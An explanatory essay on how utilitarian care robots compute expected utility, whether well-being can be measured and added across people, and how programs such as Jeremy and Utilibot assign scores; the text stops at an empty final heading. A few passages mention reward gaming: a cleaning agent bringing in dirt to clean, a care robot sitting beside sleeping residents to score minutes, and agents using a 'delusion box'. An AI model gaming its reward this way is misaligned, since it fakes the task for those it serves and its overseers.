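# Expected utility in place of the good: how utilitarian robots decide, and whether people's utilities can be measured and added

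## What does a utilitarian robot have to compute?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that brings about the most good. The philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, credits Jeremy Bentham with first stating it clearly, in the eighteenth century, and counts John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick among those who later developed it. Philosophers use "the good" to mean whatever makes an outcome better in itself, and they disagree about what that is. A utilitarian robot chooses its actions by the utilitarian standard; Cloos, in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed one for service in the home. Such a robot needs numbers to work with, and designers usually have it maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

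A robot in a care home might have one free hour and two residents, Ana and Ben, who would both be glad of its company. It can spend the hour with Ana (option A), with Ben (option B) or give each of them half an hour (option C). Nobody is in danger, nobody has made a promise and the home has no rule about how the robot spends the hour, so the robot only has to work out which option does the most good.

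### Gips's four parts

The computer scientist James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, set out what a machine would need in order to find out. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to approaches to machine ethics, call the article seminal. Gips starts from consequentialism, the family of theories on which actions are right or wrong because of their consequences; utilitarianism is its best-known member. A consequentialist robot, he writes, could have four parts:

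1. a description of how things stand in the world;
2. a procedure for listing the actions open to it;
3. a forecast of what each action would lead to;
4. a rating of each forecast situation by how good or desirable it is.

In the care home, the description would cover where Ana and Ben are and how each has spent the day. The possible actions are A, B and C. For each action, the robot predicts how the afternoon would go and assigns that afternoon a number. It then carries out the action with the highest number.

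Gips grants that a program for predicting the effects of actions is extremely difficult to write. He nevertheless places the ethical component of the system in the fourth part, and the care home bears him out. Take two robots with the same sensors, the same options and the same forecasts. They differ on no fact about how the afternoon would go. If one of them goes to Ana and the other to Ben, the difference must lie in how they score the results. (The line is not perfectly sharp. A program that never generates option C will never choose it, however well it scores, and the programmer who left C off the list has made a moral decision of a sort.)

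Most proposals for the evaluation step, Gips observes, measure the pleasure, happiness or goodness that each person gets and add up the amounts. He gives the general form as

Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the measure for person i and wᵢ is the weight that person carries. For the care home this comes to Ana's weight times Ana's measure plus Ben's weight times Ben's measure, worked out afresh for each option, with a further term for anybody else whom the choice affects.

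Changing only the weights can turn one moral outlook into another. An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which Gips notes makes the calculations easier. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. A utilitarian weights all people equally. Gips also mentions other weightings. One gives people more weight the worse off they are, in answer to critics who object that utilitarianism may reach a high total by letting a few people suffer. He suspects that most people also give extra weight to those they know well, since few would sacrifice a close relative so that two strangers in a distant country could live. A care robot that Ana's family had paid for might well give her extra weight, and the formula would allow this without any change of form. The formula also doesn't specify whose utilities to include in the sum. Gips asks whether to count people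 in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots, but does not answer.

He doubts that anyone can supply the numbers for this sum. He sees "a tremendous problem of measurement" in consequentialist theories, though they may look the most scientific and the easiest to program. He asks how anyone could forecast each person's pleasure or well-being in amounts that can be added, or even compared. For Ana and Ben, comparing would be enough. Option A beats option C if Ana loses more by giving up her second half-hour than Ben gains by having one, so the robot only has to tell which amount is larger. With a third resident, it might have to tell whether Ana's gain exceeds the other two people's gains combined, which requires amounts that can be added.

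For this reason Gips thinks that duty-based theories offer programmers more hope, and he points to the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, among them "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues instead that a consequentialist robot is easier to build, because a robot can estimate consequences by running a simulation inside itself. The two judgments are compatible, since the simulation predicts consequences and Gips is worried about how to evaluate them. Even a perfect forecast of Ana's and Ben's afternoons would not give the robot a pᵢ for either of them.

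### What is good for a person

Gips says that what pᵢ ought to measure depends on one's theory of value. The usual candidate is well-being, meaning how good a life or an outcome is for the person concerned. Well-being includes only things that are good for someone in themselves, so it excludes wealth, whose value lies in what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sorts theories of well-being into the three families that Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. To see how they differ, suppose that Ana would spend her hour laughing at old comedies, while Ben would spend his on walking exercises that hurt but that he badly wants to finish.

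According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is, so Ana's hour looks better than Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this view by imagining a soul waiting to be born, which can choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, faintly pleasant and as long as the soul likes. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life becomes the better choice once it is long enough, but many people think it never does. Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by adding quality to duration and intensity, so that some pleasures are more valuable by their nature. His critics reply that this makes well-being depend on something besides pleasure.

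Robert Nozick's experience machine is a stronger objection to hedonism. The machine would give its user whatever experiences she thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel, and she would not know that she was plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. Similarly, a hedonist care robot would score a convincing illusion of a visit from Ben's daughter as highly as the visit itself. Hedonists can answer that people who value real activities for their own sake tend to end up with more pleasure, which would explain Nozick's intuition without making it true. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the matter is unsettled, and hedonism is often dismissed on this one example without sound reason.

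Desire theories identify well-being with getting what one wants, and they may well rank Ben's painful hour higher. They owe much of their popularity to economics. Pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure, but choices can be observed, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of the preferences that choices reveal. It is hard to say which desires count. An adolescent furious with his mother may want, for a moment, to shoot himself. Counting desires over a whole life handles this case but not Parfit's addict, who wakes each morning with a strong desire for a free drug that gives him no pleasure. Each dose adds one more satisfied desire to his total. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole handles the addict, but not an orphan raised in a monastery who prefers to remain a monk because he has no idea what else there is. Another version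 of the theory therefore counts the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician is a problem for this version, because she knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. An older objection, which the entry takes from Aristotle, underlies all these cases. People want things because they think them good, but wanting things does not make them good.

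An objective list theory names several things that make a life go well, such as knowledge and friendship, and a person can benefit from them without enjoying or wanting them. The standard objection is that this is élitist. A robot with such a list might steer Ana from her comedies to a conversation with a neighbour because friendship is on the list and laughter is not. Hybrid theories count the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them, which weakens the objection. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against the threefold division of theories and proposes a broader classification.

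The designer's choice between these theories determines what information the robot needs. A robot built on hedonism must estimate how Ana and Ben feel, while one built on a desire theory must find out what they want, and perhaps what they would want if they knew more. A robot that uses an objective list needs facts about their friendships and health, and someone has to decide what goes on the list.

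### Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" hides this choice because people use it for different things. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham used it to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good or happiness, which he took to be the same thing. In his sense, the utility of the robot's visit is its tendency to please Ana. He also held that a community's interest is just the sum of its members' interests, which is where the Σ in Gips's formula comes from. The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, recounts that economists after Jevons gradually shifted the word's meaning from the tendency to produce good to the good produced, so that a person's utility came to mean her own good.

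Modern economic theory gives the word "utility" a technical meaning. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that one outcome has a higher number than another if and only if the person prefers it. The definition doesn't mention pleasure or benefit. Suppose Ben would rather the robot sat with Ana, because she has had no visitors all week. Then option A has the higher utility for Ben in the economist's sense, even if B would do him more good. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for the numbers that represent her preferences. He says this has led them into mistakes, and that moral philosophers have recently copied the habit. He recommends that we stop calling well-being "utility" at all.

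Engineers use the word in a third way. The teaching slides *Decisions under Uncertainty* define utility as a measure of how desirable a possible world is to an agent, and for a simple goal, every world that satisfies the goal gets utility 1. The agent may be a robot with no preferences beyond what its designer wrote down. Its score can encode anything, and *Expected utility agent*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, lists selfishness, altruism and a liking for paperclips as examples. The score can also encode something the designer did not intend. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that a cleaning agent measured by the dirt it cleans up may bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. Similarly, a care robot that scores a point for every minute beside a resident could get the maximum score by staying beside residents who are asleep.

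In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that their own field, computer science, uses utility as a proxy for individual goodness and the sum of utilities as a measure of social welfare, often without considering other ways to think about social good.

### Expected utility and the scale it needs

Burton and her co-authors point out another gap between the moral theory and the program. Classic utilitarianism attaches no probabilities to outcomes. A robot that has to act before it knows what will happen cannot do without them, and the usual way to bring them in is the formula

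EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The robot computes EU for each action and takes the action with the highest EU.

The teaching slides describe a robot that can take a short route past some stairs or a longer route with less risk of an accident. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the calculation. Arriving by the short route scores 100, arriving by the long route scores 85 because it takes more time, and an accident scores 0. The chance of an accident is 20% on the short route and 1% on the long one.

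Short way: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80

Long way: 0.99 × 85 + 0.01 × 0 = 84.15

The robot goes the long way, although the short way would probably lead to the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to whatever ends one has. It also lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Because expected utility theory is about means, it doesn't specify where the 100, the 85 and the 0 should come from, but it does require them to be numbers of a certain kind.

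The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) distinguished between kinds of measurement scale in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens thought the dispute was about the word "measurement". He argued that people measure whenever they assign numerals by a rule, and that different rules produce different scales, which differ in how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

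An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, and places in a race are another. The places don't show how far apart the runners were, so numbering them 1, 5 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would record the same result. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps can also be compared, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales, but "twice as hot" means nothing, since 20 is double 10 and 68 is not double 50. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

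Expected utility is an average weighted by probability, and an average is meaningful only if the differences between the scores are. Stevens therefore allows means on interval and ratio scales but, strictly speaking, not on ordinal ones. The robot at the stairs shows why ranks aren't enough. Squaring its scores gives 10,000, 7,225 and 0, which are in the same order as before. But the expected values are now 8,000 for the short way and about 7,153 for the long way, so the robot takes the stairs. If the scores were only a ranking, both sets of numbers would be equally correct, and the robot's choice would depend on which set the designer happened to type in. Converting the original scores as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the expected values to 176 and about 183.5, and the robot still goes the long way. Maximising expected utility therefore requires an interval scale, but not a ratio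 scale, on which one pleasure could be twice as great as another.

*Basic Measurement Theory* says that whether a scale is an interval scale is a matter of mathematical proof, so a designer cannot simply declare that hers is one. For the robot at the stairs, someone would have to explain what makes the drop from 85 to 0 more than five times the drop from 100 to 85. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms about preferences between gambles provide one kind of answer.

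## Why is the good replaced by expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about preferences, not the good. A designer who takes her numbers from them has already decided that a robot meant to do good may serve preferences instead. People give several reasons for this decision, but some of them justify only using a number, or taking an expectation, and not using this particular number.

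### Programming a disputed good

Philosophers still disagree about hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, but the care home's robot already needs a function that returns a value for every outcome it considers. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues from this need to preference utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one that fulfils preferences most, by ruling out the alternatives. Duty-based theories separate direct from indirect consequences, and doing harm from allowing it. The author doubts that anyone can state these distinctions precisely enough for a machine that may not think in causal chains. Even the rule against shooting people depends on consequences, since there is nothing wrong with lifting an arm and bending a finger unless the hand holds a gun. The essay also rejects hedonism, because the author sees no way to define pleasure for an arbitrary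 agent without referring to what the agent wants.

Preference utilitarianism spares the programmer from listing what is valuable. She defines what it is to have a preference, and the machine finds out what people prefer. Critics often describe a utilitarian machine doing something they say nobody wants, such as killing one patient for his organs or making everyone so happy they are bored. According to the essay, a preference utilitarian machine will not do these things if nobody wants them. It would even follow rules of duty if people wanted it to.

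The reply only covers cases where people agree. Four patients who need organs may well want the fifth patient's, and then the machine has to weigh their preferences against his. The essay accepts that some preferences must give way to more important ones. It leaves open how to define a preference simply, which it calls the only problem left. The version of the theory it favours attributes weak preferences even to bacteria, so a care robot that followed it literally would have to consider the bacteria's preferences before washing Ben's hands.

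Besides, a theory can be easy to program and wrong. Minutes at the bedside are easier to program than preferences, but nobody thinks they are what matters. So the argument also needs the premise that fulfilled preferences are reasonably close to the good, and ease of programming can't establish that. A defender can reply that somebody has to choose what counts while the dispute lasts, and a robot that serves preferences leaves most of that choice to Ana and Ben instead of the programmer. This is probably the best argument for preferences. It gives a reason to respect what the residents want, but it doesn't show that getting what they want makes their lives go well.

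### Preferences leave evidence

Economists turned to preferences because choices, unlike pleasures, happen in the open. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how machine learning makes a method out of this. A program records what a person chooses, assumes that she is more or less maximising a utility function, and looks for the function that fits her choices best. The usual way of spelling out "more or less" is a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

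P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that she chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility for her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

Suppose a comedy's utility for Ana is one unit higher than a card game's. With β = 1 she picks the comedy about 73% of the time, and with β = 2 about 88% of the time. But she would also pick it about 88% of the time if β were 1 and the comedy were two units better. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in utility. A robot that watches her can't tell whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weaker one and chooses carefully, which makes it hard to compare her utilities with Ben's.

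Even with a unit for utility, an observer couldn't tell from choices alone what a person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, or she may have a bizarre utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. The data even fit the hypothesis that people consistently choose what they least prefer. Nobody believes this, but the observer can rule it out only by bringing an assumption about people to the data.

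The paper's suggested remedy is to treat people's mistakes as the result of sensible decisions about how to use limited time and attention, an approach called resource rationality. A program built this way gives more weight to what Ana chose after long thought than to what she chose in a hurry. This is a reasonable assumption about Ana, but it means the robot serves the choices she would make on reflection, which nobody has observed. There is also evidence besides her choices, since Ana laughs at the comedy and can say whether she is enjoying it. A hedonist robot could use that evidence, so preferences have less of an advantage over pleasure here than economists have supposed.

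### Acting before the outcome is known

The robot goes to Ben at three o'clock because he is usually awake then, and finds him asleep. Judged by actual consequences, it should have gone to Ana, but no program could have applied that standard before the visit. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, recounts that utilitarians disagree about whether actual or foreseeable consequences make an act right, and that those who favour foreseeable ones point to how little anybody can know in advance.

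Of all the reasons for the substitution, this one is the hardest to dispute. A utilitarian can go on using actual consequences to judge acts afterwards, but she needs expected ones to choose between them. Still, uncertainty only tells the designer to take an expectation. It doesn't tell her of what. The robot could maximise expected pleasure or expected friendship just as well as expected satisfaction of preferences, provided that someone had measured them on a suitable scale. (Even then it would be a further question whether a person's choices between gambles reflect amounts of her good.)

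The statistician I. J. Good, in an essay on ethical machines, expected a very intelligent machine to favour a Bayesian utilitarianism. A Bayesian assigns a probability to everything she is unsure of, so on this theory the right act is the one with the greatest expected utility. Good's forecast may or may not be correct, and whether it gives us a reason to build machines that way depends on whether intelligence pushes an agent towards maximising expected utility. Many AI researchers have argued that it does.

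### Rational choice as maximisation

Suppose that Ana preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could charge her a penny each time she swapped one drink for another she preferred, and repeat the cycle until she had no money left. Arguments like this one, called money pumps, are meant to show that anyone whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is open to a sure loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have traditionally inferred from such arguments that advanced systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. If such systems are bound to have a utility function anyway, the designer's job is to give them the right one.

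The paper disputes the inference on several grounds. For many utility functions, no practical computation can find the act that maximises them, so a machine with limited resources may do better not to try. The theory also fits almost any behaviour. Even an "agent" that does nothing maximises a utility function that scores doing nothing highest. A robot that coherently pursues paperclips satisfies the theory as fully as one that coherently pursues the residents' well-being. At most, coherence could justify giving the robot some utility function or other.

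A designer can reply that she wanted the theory only to give her a compact way to write down her ends, one that also covers situations she didn't foresee, and not to choose those ends for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful largely because they are compact, and that any practical alternative has to match that compactness. A list comparing every pair of afternoons she could think of would be enormous and still wouldn't guide the robot on a new one.

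How common is the convention? Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out. They started from four much-cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, threw out those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. At least two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The results were lopsided:

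- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values;
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles;
- 90% treated values as measurable;
- 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

These numbers may not represent alignment research as a whole. Three of the four starting papers have learning from human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them will tend to share that focus. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, since those methods have it built in. They also report that annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average, but the agreement rates in their table average closer to 70%, and annotators agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treats value as one thing or several. Agreement was much better on measurability, preferences and utility maximisation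 (84% to 89%), so those three counts are probably sound for this family of papers. Still, it is striking that researchers working on aligning machines with human values so seldom say what values are.

Roff thinks that the convention implies a moral theory. Her example is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. She argues that a utilitarian of Bentham's kind does the same with pleasure and pain, learning from them which acts are good and choosing the act he expects to bring the most pleasure. She concludes that builders who rely on reinforcement learning commit themselves to hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately by the pleasure it produces.

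If Roff is right, engineers have inherited some old philosophical problems. A program that finds an unintended way to collect reward resembles Bentham's man who plays pushpin, a trivial game, because he enjoys it as much as poetry, and who does nothing wrong by Bentham's theory. Roff also cites work by Ring and Orseau showing that learning agents able to alter their own inputs will use a "delusion box" that gives them high reward whatever is happening outside. She compares this with Nozick's experience machine.

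Roff foresees the objection that "utility" means something different in reinforcement learning, and answers that reinforcement learning is the mathematical form of utilitarian reasoning. That seems half right, since both aim to maximise a score. But utilitarianism also gives everybody's good equal weight in the score, which reinforcement learning doesn't require. A program that maximises its own reward is more like Gips's egoist. A designer could also write a reward that punishes every lie and ignores pleasure, and the resulting program would look more like a believer in duties. Roff is still right that designing a reward is a moral decision. Whoever writes the care robot's reward decides whether Ana's afternoon counts and how it compares with Ben's, even if she thinks she is just tuning a parameter.

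### What people want and what is good for them

Ana may send the robot away because she believes, wrongly, that it films her for her children. Ben may ask for nothing because he spent years in places where asking got him nothing. Philosophers call preferences like Ben's adaptive. They are a serious problem for a robot that adds up preferences, because the most deprived people may have learned to want the least, and the robot would then keep passing them over in favour of more demanding people.

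Other preferences are about somebody else's life, like Ben's wish that the robot should sit with Ana. If the robot counts both his preference and hers, it counts her visit twice. Ben's wish is kind, but Roff imagines a misanthrope who enjoys pinching people. A beneficial machine surely shouldn't plan this for him, but to refuse, it would have to know both his values and the moral ones, and decide between them.

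Defenders of preferences usually respond by correcting them. The robot should count what Ana would want if she knew that there was no camera, and what Ben would want if he had lived in kinder places, and it should leave out the pinching. These repairs are sensible and bring the robot's numbers closer to well-being, but they give up the advantages that made preferences attractive. The robot could start from choices because they are observable, but nobody can observe what Ben would want after a different life. Preferences were also meant to spare the designer from deciding what is good, and she can't exclude the pinching without deciding that it is bad.

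Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference records only that one option ranks above another, not why. Ana picks the comedy because it is funny, and Ben picks the exercises because he wants to walk again. A robot that knows only the rankings can't tell whether Ana will want the comedy on the day of a friend's funeral, while one that understood her reasons could make a fair guess. The paper argues that people build their preferences out of such reasons, so a system should start from the reasons rather than the preferences.

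The obvious reply is to put the reasons into the utility function by scoring humour, health and companionship separately and then combining the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but raise two difficulties. First, concepts such as helpfulness are too complicated to treat as simple measurements, because judging whether an act was helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do. Second, combining the scores assumes that one value can always be exchanged for another at some rate.

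### Values without a rate of exchange

In the paper's example, a person can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither. If she found the options equally good, a small bonus for emigrating would settle the matter, as a penny settles a choice between two identical coats. If the bonus leaves her just as undecided, she has a preferential gap. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function represents them exactly, because a utility function gives each option a number and so must rank one higher or rank them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments, which indicate that real people have incomplete preferences.

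*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes how a machine learns from a person who can't compare some options. Developers of language models commonly show an annotator two answers and make her pick one. If she can't compare them, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The paper proves that the machine's model will then represent her as less than fully rational, because it has no way to record that she can't compare the answers and treats this as an error.

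Defenders of complete preferences have a money pump for this case too. Suppose the woman starts with an offer to emigrate and receive a bonus. She has no preference between that and staying, so she may swap it for staying. She also has no preference between staying and emigrating without the bonus, so she may swap again, and she will have lost the bonus and gained nothing. Elliott Thornley has pointed out that she can avoid this by refusing any offer she likes less than something she has already given up, which rules out the second swap. Her choice then depends on what she turned down earlier, and a defender of completeness can object that the past should make no difference to what it is rational to do now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this principle is the one to give up. They seem to be right, since it is hardly irrational to remember a lost bonus.

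A more practical defence is that people who say their freedom has no price still accept jobs and move house, and that the robot has to spend its hour somewhere. Both points are true, but a choice that a person had to make doesn't establish a rate of exchange if she might as easily have chosen the other way. And a robot that records a gap in its ranking can ask, or take turns, whereas a robot with a complete ranking would go to the same resident every day because of a difference that doesn't exist.

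Some people find two values easy to compare because they always put one first. Ordinary numbers can't represent this, since enough small gains of the same size will always exceed any one large loss. Benavoli and colleagues propose lexicographic utilities, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot compares two options by the most important value and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If privacy came before comfort, no amount of comfort would justify a breach of privacy. But under uncertainty, almost anything the robot does for Ana's comfort slightly changes the chance of some breach of privacy, so exact ties would be rare and her comfort would hardly ever count. Rounding away tiny differences in risk would help, but then the robot would accept a small enough risk to privacy for the sake of comfort.

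Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms among themselves. A care robot's norms might forbid it to deceive Ben about his daughter, whatever he would prefer. The home has no rule for the free hour. The residents could agree on one, perhaps that the robot alternates between them, and then it would need no utilities to plan its afternoon. If they agreed only that the hour should go where it does the most good, the robot would have to score outcomes again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this. They say that people are often willing to trade their values off against each other within a narrow task, and that a utility function limited to that task may serve well enough.

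### Good for whom?

Even if the robot could measure completely and accurately what is good for Ana and what is good for Ben, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard would object to adding the two. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good is good only because it is good for someone. She thinks this holds even for tools. A hammer is a good hammer because it lets a creature with arms and hands drive in nails, and it is no use to a fish. She concludes that adding up goods across creatures makes no sense. Her reason, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, is that something good for me and something good for you do not necessarily make up anything that is good for anyone, and no one enjoys the total of Ana's good and Ben's.

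*Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard* discusses the case of Jill's convertible, which Jack would enjoy more than Jill does. A utilitarian would have to favour giving it to him. Korsgaard says that this would be better for Jack and worse for Jill, and that there is nothing more to say about which outcome is better. In her view, the difficulty with adding goods appears only when one person has to lose for the total to rise. Adding looks sensible at first because everyone agrees that helping both Jack and Jill is better than helping only Jack, and nobody loses in that case.

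The care robot's choice is of the difficult kind, because option A is better for Ana and worse for Ben than option B, and option C, splitting the hour, gives each of them only part of it. On Korsgaard's view, the robot could call a change an improvement only if it made somebody better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). Sitting with both residents at once might be one, if they both liked that better. But on her view none of A, B and C is the best outcome. She also denies, in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, that there is any standpoint from which to rank the individuals for whom things are good. Measuring utility more accurately wouldn't answer her objection, and neither would going back from utility to the good, because she objects to adding across people.

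*Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* makes the same complaint against the critics of adding. Someone who has separate desires for fudge and chocolate would rather have both than one, while someone who is content with either has a single desire for something sweet. Similarly, the essay argues, a person who cares about Ana's well-being and separately about Ben's will want more of these desires satisfied rather than fewer. Critics of adding are content when only some people do well, so on this account they don't care about each person separately.

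This explains how a total can matter without being good for some further person, since it matters to anyone who cares about both Ana and Ben. But in the fudge and chocolate case, nothing has to be given up, and Korsgaard already accepts that helping two people is better than helping one of them. When Ana must lose for Ben to gain, someone who cares about both needs to know how much weight each loss deserves, and she can't learn that by counting her desires. Caring about both does give her a reason to compare the losses, which is more than Korsgaard allows.

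Korsgaard's view has its own difficulty. If Ana had to give up one minute so that Ben could have fifty-nine, most people would call this the better outcome, but Korsgaard can't. She can say that it is the right thing to do, because she holds that people have moral reasons to promote one another's good, though not at others' expense. The robot would then have to decide what it owes each resident, and whether Ben's fifty-nine minutes come at Ana's expense when neither had a claim to the hour. It is hard to see how anyone could decide that without comparing the one minute with the fifty-nine.

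## Where do the numbers in robot ethics programs come from?

Programmers who wanted an ethical machine have had to compare the one minute with the fifty-nine, and they have mostly done so by choosing numbers. Their programs differ in what gets a score, who sets the score, and how they handle actions that affect more than one person.

### Asking the user

The simplest way to find out how Ana would feel about a visit is to have somebody guess. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that uses such guesses to implement hedonistic act utilitarianism. The user describes an action, names a person it affects and picks one of five phrases for how that person would feel, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable". The user also picks whether that feeling is very, somewhat or not very likely. Jeremy converts the five phrases into 2, 1,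 0, −1 and −2 and the three likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose a staff member at the care home enters that either resident would very likely find the robot's company very pleasurable, and that a resident without company feels nothing either way. Going to Ana then scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and so does going to Ben. Splitting the hour scores 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2, so Jeremy recommends option C. It does so because it has no entry for how long a pleasure lasts, which Bentham counted, so half an hour scores as much as an hour. If the program also multiplied by the length of the visit in hours, all three options would score 1.6. A careful user could correct for this by rating the shorter visits only somewhat pleasurable, but Jeremy would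 then just be adding up the user's own ethical judgments.

The choice also depends on the numbers assigned to the phrases. A great pleasure that is somewhat likely scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, which beats a modest pleasure that is very likely, at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the programmers had made "very pleasurable" worth 1.5, the great pleasure would score 0.75 and lose. The user supplies only an ordering of five phrases. The programmers turned it into an interval scale by spacing the numbers evenly, but gave no reason to think that pleasures are evenly spaced. Jeremy also assigns 2 to both Ana's and Ben's "very pleasurable", which treats their pleasures as equal although nobody has compared them.

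Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person, given the same data. It does the arithmetic strictly and impartially, and an ideal version would consider every possible action. This is probably right, but Gips saw a tremendous problem in getting the data. If the data are guesses, impartial arithmetic doesn't make them more accurate.

They gave up on the theory for a different reason. It can require killing one person to save five. Their next program, MedEthEx, weighs several duties. It advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethics expert rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale of at most −2 to 2, and says which action is right. From four such cases, the program learned a rule that covered the other fourteen possible cases. The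 researchers didn't simply add up the ratings, because they found that fixed weights couldn't express how the duties relate to each other.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a similar rule in Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. An overseer, typically a physician, enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long the harm would take to occur and the benefit to disappear. The robot uses these numbers to decide when to remind the patient and when to email the overseer. It applies a learned rule instead of calculating a sum, but a person still enters the numbers. A physician can judge the harm of a missed dose much better than a stranger can judge Ana's pleasure.

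The same article imagines two residents who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to one of them because the other watched her favourite programme the day before. It can decide this without estimating how much either woman enjoys television, but its choice may not produce the most enjoyment.

### Reading the body

Cloos wanted scores that nobody has to guess, so the first version of his Utilibot, a design he sketched in 2005, would take them from the user's vital signs. A wearable monitor would send the robot the user's electrocardiogram, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would interpret them with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and attaches probabilities to the links, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure. A second network would cover dangers in the house, such as the probability of a fall given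 a wet floor. A third would connect both to the robot's possible actions and their utilities, and a planner would look for the course of action with the highest expected utility. The robot should therefore wait to mop the kitchen floor until the user is unlikely to walk through the kitchen.

Cloos's utility scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. He suggests that a body temperature of 108°F or more would get −1000 if it is fatal, and a high fever of 104°F might get −800. He argues that the scale isn't arbitrary because the best values for vital signs are facts about the human species.

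Physiology does establish which temperature is best and which ones kill. It doesn't establish the −800. Consider a choice between a certain fever of 104°F and a gamble with an 89% chance of death and an 11% chance of perfect vital signs:

Fever: −800

Gamble: 0.89 × (−1000) + 0.11 × 1000 = −780

A robot that maximises expected utility on this scale would take the gamble. No physician would, so the fever's score must be far too low. The scale ranks the three outcomes correctly but gets the distances between them badly wrong. A better thermometer wouldn't fix this, because it measures temperature rather than how bad it is to have that temperature.

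Cloos knew that vital signs are only part of well-being, so he planned a second version that would measure pleasure and pain, partly with a questionnaire. Both versions have only one user. The first could look after Ana or Ben, but it had no way to choose between them. Version 3.0 would add a second person, along with methods from game theory, the study of how agents act when the results depend on one another's choices. Game theory takes each person's utilities as given, so the robot couldn't use it to work out how to weigh one person's utilities against another's.

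### Trolleys and lies

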